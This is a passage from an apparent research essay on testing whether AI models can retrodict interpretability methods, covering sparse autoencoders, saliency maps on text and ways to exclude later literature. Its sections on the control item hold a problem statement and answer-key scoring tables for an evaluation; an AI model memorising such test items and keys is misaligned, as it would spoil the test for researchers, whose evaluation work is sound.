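| How the amounts are found | A search for each patch | One pass through the encoder |

The last row shows a real difference. An SAE is trained to estimate in one step what the older algorithm finds by searching. LISTA, an algorithm that comes up again later, is between the two because it uses a few learned steps.

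Neurons also play different roles in the two settings. In the theory of the cortex, the neurons are the sparse elements. In an SAE, the neurons of the network under study take the place of the pixels, and the sparse elements belong to a second network, which the researcher builds. A model that simply matched neurons to neurons would instead propose training the original network so that few of its neurons are active at once, which is close to the penalty on activations that Elhage and colleagues considered as a separate remedy. A judge should therefore check what role a proposal gives to the network's own neurons.

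### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons is enough to show when the method works. Suppose it stores three features, as arrows of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{f}_1=(1,0),\qquad \mathbf{f}_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbf{f}_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only the second feature is active, at strength 2, the activation vector is $(-1,\sqrt3)$. An SAE that has learned the three arrows, with $\mathbf{b}=0$, takes the dot product of this vector with each arrow and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which leaves the correct feature strengths, (0, 2, 0). The first neuron alone could not have identified the feature, because it also has the value −1 when only the third feature is active at strength 2.

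Perfect reconstruction alone does not determine the coefficients, because the three arrows add up to zero and adding the same amount $t$ to all three coefficients leaves the vector unchanged. The coefficients $(t,\,2+t,\,t)$ therefore fit perfectly for every $t$. If no coefficient may be negative, then $t \ge 0$, and their sum, $2+3t$, is smallest at $t=0$. The sparsity penalty thus selects the true description from infinitely many that fit equally well. However, a trained SAE also tends to underestimate the true strength slightly, because with the other latents at zero, the loss $(2-c)^2+\alpha c$ is lowest at $c=2-\alpha/2$.

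If all three features are active at strength 1, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no method can recover the features from it. Unequal strengths can be more misleading. Strengths of 5, 4 and 4 give (1, 0), the same vector as the first feature alone at strength 1, so sparse coding would report one weak feature when three strong ones were present.

With two active features, searching and guessing give different results. If the first has strength 3 and the second has strength 1, a search with a very small penalty and no negative coefficients finds approximately (3, 1, 0). The SAE works in a single step, and its products are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so it misses the second feature.

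The method is therefore apt when features are sparse. If each feature is present independently in 5% of inputs, all three occur together in one input in 8,000. If each is present in 90% of inputs, they occur together in 73% of them, and most of the answers are wrong. A later section uses this dense case as a test item. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a similar example with colours. Three dimensions of colour do not fit in a plane, but a dictionary of arrows can still represent the primary and secondary colours sparsely. White contains all three primaries equally, so with arrows like the three above it would land on the same point as black.

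For larger layers, compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives a rule for how sparse the features must be. To recover $k$ active features out of $n$, a layer needs on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ neurons. This rule assumes that the features' directions are already known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for neural networks and turns to sparse coding because it also learns the directions. A proposal that names only compressed sensing therefore accounts for the sparsity of the features but not for the need to learn their directions.

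### How the method reached interpretability

Interpretability researchers could find sparse coding in language research, which had already borrowed it from neuroscience. Language researchers applied it to word vectors, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words. Papers from 2012 and 2014 had found that sparse word vectors were easier to interpret. In June 2015, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, also made them overcomplete, citing Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the idea. They turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which 91% were zeros.

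To test whether the new dimensions meant anything, they showed judges five words, four of which scored high on one dimension, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The judges were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones (guessing would give 20%). Among the words that scored highest on one of the sparse dimensions were "fracture", "breathing", "wound" and "tissue".

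Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) came even closer to the later problem in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They asked how one vector can represent a word with several meanings, such as "tie" (a piece of clothing or a drawn match). They argued that the meanings "reside in linear superposition", so that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. To check this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ones, learned new vectors for them, and compared these with the predicted sums. With 1,000 merged pairs and one common type of word vector, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction.

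Arora and colleagues also faced the problem of the three arrows, because the vector for "tie" can be split in infinitely many ways. They solved it by requiring all words to share about 2,000 "discourse atoms" and each word to use only a few. "Tie" then has to use the same clothing atom as "shoe" and "jacket". They noted that this was sparse coding and cited Olshausen and Field.

The sparse autoencoder also had precedents in interpretability. Barez and colleagues trace it back through work on sparse coding from 2006 and 2011. In 2018, *xSense* used one to split word vectors into separate senses and linked the resulting directions to Arora and colleagues' atoms. *Word Equations* (2020) used sparse coding to make word vectors interpretable. In March 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the activations inside BERT.

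Elhage and colleagues named sparse coding as a remedy for superposition in September 2022. They warned that nobody would know how many features to look for, and that a large language model might require factoring a table with millions of rows and billions of columns into something a thousand times larger. A model trained on this paper can copy the answer. A later addition to the web version reveals even more by reporting early success with a sparse autoencoder on toy models.

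Sharkey and colleagues described that success in an interim report in December 2022. They generated artificial activations with 256 dimensions from 512 known directions, about five of them active at a time, and trained an SAE on them. The SAE recovered the directions, which slightly surprised the researchers because they had thought it might reconstruct the activations well without finding them. So even after the method had been named in print, people working on the problem were unsure it would succeed. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from the artificial case that they called for more experiments.

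In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues extended this work to larger models from the open Pythia family. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples and then use the description to predict where else it would be active. SAE features scored higher on average than single neurons, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported interpretable features in a one-layer language model, including one for DNA sequences.

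### What a hit would prove at each cutoff

The value of a correct proposal depends on how much of this history the model could have read.

| Cutoff | What the literature already contained | What a hit would show |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | Sparse coding of images; sparse word vectors that were not overcomplete | The model made the whole borrowing |
| End of 2016 | Overcomplete word vectors (Faruqui and colleagues); word senses in superposition (Arora and colleagues) | It extended the method from word vectors to a network's layers |
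| End of 2018 | A sparse autoencoder on word vectors (*xSense*) | The same; naming an SAE adds nothing |
| End of 2020 | Polysemantic neurons and the idea of superposition (Olah and colleagues) | It connected this diagnosis with the work on word vectors |
| End of 2021 | Sparse coding of BERT's activations (Yun and colleagues) | It found or remembered a close precedent |
| October 2022 | Sparse coding named as a remedy for superposition (Elhage and colleagues) | It can read |
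| End of 2022 | An SAE that recovers known features (Sharkey and colleagues) | Nothing beyond recall |

The end of 2014 looks like the best cutoff, since the model would have to take sparse coding from another field. But researchers had not yet posed the problem in its later form, so the experimenter would have to write the problem statement with hindsight.

The end of 2020 is a better compromise, because Olah and colleagues' description of polysemantic neurons can serve as the problem statement and nobody had yet published the application to BERT. But a hit at that date is a smaller achievement than the phrase "from neuroscience to interpretability" suggests. Arora and colleagues had already described a case in which one vector mixes several meanings and sparse coding separates them. A model trained on their paper only has to apply the same method to a layer's activations, which also form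 a vector. It would be fair to report this as a step between neighbouring parts of machine learning. The experimenter could ask the model for the source of the idea, but the answer may be inaccurate.

A model's failure to propose sparse coding is more informative the later its training cutoff. A failure with a 2014 cutoff means little. A model with an October 2022 cutoff has the answer in its training data, so if it fails, it has a more basic problem. That later case can therefore also test whether the model uses its training data at all. A later section covers which models have suitable cutoffs.

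### Whether the answer key is sound

So far the test has treated sparse coding as the right answer. Researchers have since questioned whether SAEs find real features in language models, and the answer key has to account for those doubts.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so its features should be much harder to explain. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe each one, then use the description to judge whether highlighted words really activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where every word entered the network as fresh noise, the scores were near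 chance.

One possible reason is that language is sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences. A random network may preserve this sparsity, which would let the SAE recover the words. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained networks that the scores missed. At every layer, latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words. In trained networks, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against SAEs.

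In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of SAEs, using artificial activations with known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, compared with two per dimension in Sharkey and colleagues' data. About 20 features were active at a time. They set each SAE to the correct number of features and active latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9% of the features.

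The rule from compressed sensing helps explain why this was hard. For 20 active features out of 3,200, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 101, and the layer had 100 dimensions. The rule leaves out a constant factor, so this does not show that the task was at the limit, but the layer had few dimensions to spare. Since TopK recovered nearly all of the features, the layer held enough information to recover them, and the other three types failed to use it.

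Korznikov and colleagues then made some features more common than others, as is probably the case in language, with some active in one input in 16 and others in one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7% to 9%, and almost all the recovered features were common ones. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use an SAE to find a rare but dangerous behaviour.

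For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. Some had random feature directions that training could not change, and some had a random encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, the handicapped SAEs did about as well as the ordinary ones:

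| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a targeted fact by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs are only partly random. Training can turn a soft-frozen direction into a combination of 0.8 times its starting direction and 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can still bring it to a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The other versions train either the encoder or the directions on real data. The comparison shows, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, that the usual scores are not enough to validate an SAE, but it does not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

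The result also seems to conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that SAE features are easier to interpret than random directions, but the baselines differ. Cunningham and colleagues measured only how far each activation pointed along a random direction, while the frozen SAEs learned when to use each random direction and could use only a few at a time. Sparsity itself may produce much of the apparent meaning. In Olshausen and Field's 1996 data, kurtosis, which is high when most coefficients are near zero and a few are large, was already 7 with random basis functions and rose to 20 after learning. This hints that forcing any dictionary to be sparse makes its elements look selective, although learning made them much more so.

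The case for SAEs is stronger where researchers intervene in the network or know what it should represent. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model sentences in which one person hands something to another, then edited its activations to change its prediction of who receives it. They needed to edit fewer SAE features than principal components to get the same effect. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games far better with trained networks than with random ones. Bricken and colleagues' description scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones, which agrees with Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was wider for small models.

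In the retrodiction test, sparse coding is therefore a sound answer if the layer is in superposition. The TopK result shows that the method can work in that case even when the task is hard, but superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The answer key should accept a proposal that includes the conditions the method needs and a way to check them, even if it is more tentative than the 2023 papers. One good check is to run the method on a network with random weights. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2020 could have suggested this check, because researchers had already used it on saliency maps.

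## Saliency maps, a borrowed method that fitted language models poorly

Researchers developed saliency maps for image classifiers and later applied them to text. The method became popular there even though words lack some of the properties that made it reasonable for pixels. A model asked to suggest a way of explaining a text classifier may recommend saliency just because many papers use it. The case is therefore a useful negative control, although the evidence against the method is mixed.

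### From pixels to words

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for a class such as "dog". They began with an easy case. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how important that pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

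$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and the gradient $w$ gives the rate at which that score changes with each pixel. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its entry in $w$, or the largest of its three absolute values if the image is in colour. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The maps were good enough to locate objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, boxes drawn from them had an error of 46.4%, although the network was trained only on image labels. The winning entry, which was trained on object positions, had an error of 29.9%.

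*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the same approximation to text. A language network turns each word into a vector, or embedding, and the gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each number in that vector. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) objected that the approximation relied on the "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the input features. The objection is fair, but it also applies to images.

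The gradient also fails where a function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises along with $x$ until $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, which suggests that $x$ is irrelevant, yet the function has climbed from 0 to 1 on the way from $x=0$. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance:

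$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

On the path from a baseline of 0 to $x=2$, the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole path, so the score is 0.

Both scores are correct. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the feature scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. In this example, $f(2)-f(0)=1$ and $f(2)-f(1)=0$. The method therefore explains the difference in output between two inputs, and the user chooses the second input.

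Integrated gradients is itself a borrowed method. Sundararajan and colleagues trace its formula to the Aumann–Shapley method in economics, which divides a project's cost among its participants according to their demands. The baseline in that method is a demand of zero, which any participant could have.

### What is different about text

For an image classifier, the counterpart of zero demand is a black image. It is a valid input that contains no object, and the network usually gives it a score near zero. This makes it a plausible baseline, though an imperfect one. The formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on it.

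A sequence of words has no obvious neutral baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding. They acknowledged that it was not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that an all-zero vector could lie very close to the embedding of a meaningful word. It proposes using the mask token instead, a placeholder that BERT and similar models learn to replace with a suitable word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the mask token with the padding token, which fills up short texts. For a sequence of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding, so padding was far from neutral.

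Even the mask is unavailable in most of today's large language models, which are autoregressive (they predict each token from those before it) and are trained without masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that they have no trained baseline at all. It instead applies integrated gradients to a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so a mask does represent the absence of information.

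Words are also discrete, so a word like "good" can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The gradient therefore measures the effect of a change that no writer could make, and most of the path from baseline to input runs through points that correspond to no text. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an extra step that applications to text require, which is to turn the gradient into one score per word. A user can take the size of the gradient, average its entries, or multiply it by the embedding, and the choice matters a great deal.

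Finally, the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. Suppose a classifier scores a review by the formula $b-2ab$, where $a$ is 1 if the review contains "not" and $b$ is 1 if it contains "good". "Good" alone scores 1 and "not good" scores −1. With an empty text as the baseline, integrated gradients attribute −1 to "not" and 0 to "good". These add up to the correct score, but deleting "good" would change the score from −1 to 0, so an attribution of zero doesn't mean the word had no effect. Word order raises a similar problem, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Pixels depend on their arrangement too, but a person looking at a saliency map can see that the bright pixels form a dog's head, whereas highlighted words don't show which of them work together.

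### Sanity checks

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained network. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. In a second test, they trained networks to memorize shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

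Plain gradient maps passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. In the weight test, its maps did not change however many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost immediately. The outline comes from the factor $x_i-x'_i$, which is the photograph itself when the baseline is black.

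These results depend partly on the choice of task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation picked out the right object and passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for practical tasks.

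Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that integrated gradients did better on text than on images. They fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences from film reviews and then randomized its layers in the same way. The scores changed immediately, and their median similarity to the original scores was close to zero. This is probably because a word's score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding, so the positive and negative parts of the input's own pattern largely cancel.

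Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They built classifiers from four pretrained encoders (BERT and three relatives) for each of four datasets. They trained two copies of each classifier that differed only in the random starting values of the final layers, and kept a third copy whose final layers were untrained. For each saliency method, they then compared the highest-ranked quarter of the words between copies, measuring overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either.

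| Method | Overlap between two trained copies | Overlap between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Random choices would overlap by about 14%. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that hides different combinations of words and measures the effect, clearly distinguished the untrained copy, while the plain gradient did not at all.

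The two studies probably disagree because they reduced the gradient to one score in different ways. Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept the signs, while Zafar and colleagues used only the gradient's size. Random final layers may scramble the signs without changing which words the encoder responds to most. Zafar and colleagues also left the pretrained encoder intact, so their result shows that gradient scores carry little information about the final layers, which is less serious than carrying none about the network.

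### Planted words and an impossibility theorem

The sanity checks show whether an explanation depends on the network, but not whether it is right. To test that, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained text classifiers whose reasons they knew. They enlarged three datasets by a fifth with examples containing invented words that determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. In the simplest version, one invented word meant "positive" and another "negative". In the "ordered pair" version, both words appeared and their order determined the label. Classifiers trained on the mixed data got close to 100% on new examples with the invented words, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, so the first group must have relied on those words. A good saliency method should rank them at the top.

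These are some of the results for BERT, given as the share of the planted words that each method ranked at the top. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews.

| Method | SST-2, one word | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDb, one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by size | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gradient, averaged | 41% | 42% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29% | 31% | 59% |
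| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 71% | 71% | 99% |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 79% | 14% | 28% |

Changing the baseline from a mask to padding cut the integrated gradients result for the ordered pair from 71% to 14%, and users had no rule for choosing a trustworthy baseline in advance. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made almost no difference. The plain gradient, which integrated gradients were supposed to improve on, found nearly everything as long as the user took its size. But on LSTMs, an older type of network, the same method found only about half of the planted words in six of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Still, the first row of the table is evidence against the claim that gradient saliency never works on text.

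The theoretical case against integrated gradients is stronger, but it has less to do with text. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. Two functions can both equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$, with one rising as it passes through $x=2$ and the other falling. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give both functions a score of 1 at $x=2$, so the user cannot tell from the score whether increasing $x$ would raise or lower the output.

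Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds for every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. If the class of possible models is flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, then for any two behaviours near the input, there are models with those behaviours that receive the same score. Without further knowledge of the model, the user can do no better than guess which behaviour it has. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when the change to the input is small enough.

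Their experiments on eight tabular and image datasets agree with the theory. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Simpler local methods sometimes did better on tables, but on images no method clearly beat chance. They recommend the more direct approach of changing the input repeatedly and watching what the model does.

The theorem rules out a common way of reading the scores. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical study that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome. The theorem covers both text and images, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients fit text worse. It also doesn't contradict completeness, which concerns the difference from a baseline.

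### Input attribution in 2025 and 2026

Most of these tests used image classifiers or text models of BERT's generation. The evidence on newer models is no more settled. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven autoregressive models, most with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of words that a method ranked highest, deleted the rest, and checked how much of the model's prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of words of the same size.

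Gradient scores beat fewer than half of the random sets in 14 of 28 combinations of model and task. Attention scores, which use the weights a model assigns to earlier words, did this poorly in only 4 of 28. In the bad cases, the gradient often ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence highest and ignored "gorgeous". But gradients also produced the best result, beating 97% of the random sets for one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

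Some of this variation comes from the test. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with random ones instead of deleting them, the attention score for a smaller Llama model on the same task fell from 86% to 43%, while the gradient score stayed at about 83%. Altered texts can be so unnatural that a model's response to them means little. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how often replacing words with an "unknown word" token produced text outside the normal range for the model. This happened in under 2% of cases for a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned on the task, but in at least 98% for the general instruction-following version. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out another flaw in some tests. If a word's score determines its chance of being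 kept, a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone.

Researchers still use and develop these methods. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares gradients and integrated gradients with other methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients are good at finding explicit keywords in hateful posts but miss words that matter because of their context, which is roughly what one would expect from the "not good" example. Barez and colleagues recommend input attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but consider it insufficient on its own for explaining how the model computed its answer.

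### Gradients inside the network

The same mathematics works better when researchers use it to study a network's internal components. In attribution patching, they run the network on two real texts that differ in one respect, such as a name. Let $a$ be a component's activation for the first text and $a'$ its activation for the second. The approximate effect of swapping one for the other is

$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

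where $L$ is the output of interest. This estimates the effect of every component from a few passes through the network, where making each swap separately would require thousands. Attribution graphs go further and estimate how internal features influence one another as well as the output.

Two of the objections to saliency on text do not apply here. Activations are continuous, so a small change in one makes sense, and the second text replaces the artificial baseline. The linear approximation can still be wrong, but researchers can check the important cases by making the swap. Barez and colleagues count circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, among the mainstream approaches, though they caution that the resulting graphs may capture only part of the computation. Gradient attribution is one of the tools for circuit discovery. An answer key that penalized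 every mention of gradients would therefore be wrong.

### The control item

The negative control is the use of gradient saliency or integrated gradients, as developed for image classifiers, to explain a language model's output by scoring its input words. It does not include saliency for images, the loan of the formula from economics, or gradient attribution to internal components. The problem statement might read:

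> Researchers explain an image classifier's decision by scoring each pixel with a gradient, either taken at the image or averaged along a path from a black image to it. They now want to know why a text classifier labelled a film review negative. Suggest a method.

The statement should not ask how to check the method, because that would prompt the caution that the item is supposed to detect.

A bad answer recommends integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, presents completeness as a guarantee that the scores are right, and offers to highlight the most important words. A good answer points out that a review has no equivalent of a black image. It might suggest computing the scores from several baselines to see whether they agree, and planting an invented word that determines the label to see whether the method finds it. One specific mismatch, or one check that the method could fail, is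 enough. A remark that saliency maps "should be interpreted with care" earns no credit, because it is just as true of any other method.

How an answer scores depends on whether the answer key records what researchers adopted or what fits the problem:

| Answer | Key based on adoption | Key based on aptness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, no reservations | Full credit | False alarm |
| A gradient method, with a named mismatch or a validity check | Full credit | Full credit |
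| Replacing words and watching the output, with care to keep the text natural | No credit | Full credit |
| Rejecting all gradient methods | No credit | Partial credit at most |

Under the adoption key, the first two answers score the same and the third is penalized, even though it is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Attribution was clearly adopted, and Bereska and Gavves treat it as one of four main approaches to interpretability. Its popularity is easy to understand, since the methods take little compute, need only a few lines of code and produce pictures that people find persuasive. But how right an explanation looks is a poor guide to how well it reflects the model. On one task, Basu and Chakraborty found essentially no correlation between how well the words a method selected matched those that people had marked as important and how well they preserved the model's prediction.

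The last row is there because a model could pass a negative control by objecting to everything. Its answer on saliency maps is informative only when compared with its answer on a borrowed method that does fit, such as sparse coding.

A training cutoff of September 2018 would suit the item well, because integrated gradients had been published by then but the checks by Adebayo and colleagues had not. A model could still have learned the point about the zero embedding from Sundararajan and colleagues, who mention it, so proposing a test with random weights or planted words would be more impressive. A current model could be recalling either answer, because the criticisms are now almost as well known as the method.

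Changing the problem can help to distinguish a model that understood the objection from one that memorized it. For example, the problem statement could add that the network learned during training to treat a mask as a missing word, as a masked diffusion model does. A model that understood the objection should then accept the mask as a baseline but still raise the concern about how words combine. A model that still says text has no natural baseline has probably memorized the objection.

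## Keeping the later literature out of the model

Both test items assume that the model has no access to what researchers published later. An experimenter can try to ensure this by restricting what the model can search, telling it to ignore later knowledge, training a model only on old text, or removing a result that a model has already learned. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose a discovery that came after the model's training ended.

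### Restricting the search

The easiest option is to control which documents the model can look up. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *IdeaScientist* for a system that looks in other fields for solutions to machine-learning problems. The system could search only papers from before 1 January 2026, and its test problems came from 277 papers published after that date.

Controlling the search does not remove what a model learned in training. Four of the five language models came out between March and May 2026, so their training data may include some of the target papers. Only GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is too old to have been trained on them. One version of the system was also trained further, with a reward that partly measured agreement with 14,500 other papers from the same months. The test papers were not among them, but this training could still have taught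 the system which kinds of solution were popular in 2026. Liu and colleagues say that their results show performance with a controlled search and don't prove that the models had no prior knowledge of the targets.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

An experimenter can also ask a current model to answer as if it were, say, December 2020. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. When asked directly for a fact that had since changed, such as the name of the US president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. For words that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok", they did so about 70% of the time.

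The success rate of pretended cutoffs fell to 19.2% when the later event only influenced the answer. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody foresaw the pandemic that moved them to 2021. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a retrodiction test, where the problem statement doesn't ask about sparse autoencoders but having read about them affects which method the model proposes.

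Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the leak more directly in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before any model's training data ended, and the other answers became known after every model's training data had ended. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions.

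Human forecasters scored similarly on the older questions (0.232) and the newer ones (0.243), so the older questions were not simply easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both.

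Reading the model's reasoning would not have exposed the problem, since over 98% of the reasoning contained no explicit reference to later events. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. An instruction to forget sparse autoencoders would probably work poorly, because interpretability researchers have written a great deal about them since 2023.

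The two studies report conflicting results for models trained to reason at length. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, DeepSeek-R1 gave the older answer to about 71% of the questions like the Olympics one, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models leaked more than the others. The studies probably measured different things. A reasoning model can work out what someone in 2018 would have said by identifying what the pandemic changed, but it is then using its later knowledge to simulate ignorance.

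A model told to act as if it had not read the later literature could also fail a retrodiction test by leaving out too much. It might associate sparse coding with the interpretability papers of 2023 and withhold it to comply, although the method dates from the 1990s. The experimenter would then record a failure even though the model had recognized that sparse coding suited the problem.

### Models trained only on old text

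A model that wasn't trained on the later literature has no knowledge of it to suppress. Several groups have trained such models on text from before the First or Second World War. Talkie is the largest of the three below. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training on books, newspapers, patents and journals from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and compares the models on a benchmark of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025.

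| | Talkie | TypewriterLM | GPT-1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 3.29 billion |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens |
| Cutoff | End of 1930 | 1913 | 1900 |
| Easy grade-school science questions | 55.8% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
| Events before the cutoff that it could explain | 53.3% | 20.3% | 13.5% |
| Events after the cutoff that it could explain | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

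Even these models' training data contains some later text. Asked who was president in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering, which can miss a modern document that an archive has misdated or a modern introduction to an old book. TypewriterLM could explain the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because an archive had dated every volume of a long-running series to the year the series began.

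A low leakage rate can also be misleading. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model with a cutoff of 1875, showed no leakage on the benchmark, but it could explain only 0.5% of the events from before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that a failure to recall later events is evidence against leakage only if the model can recall earlier ones.

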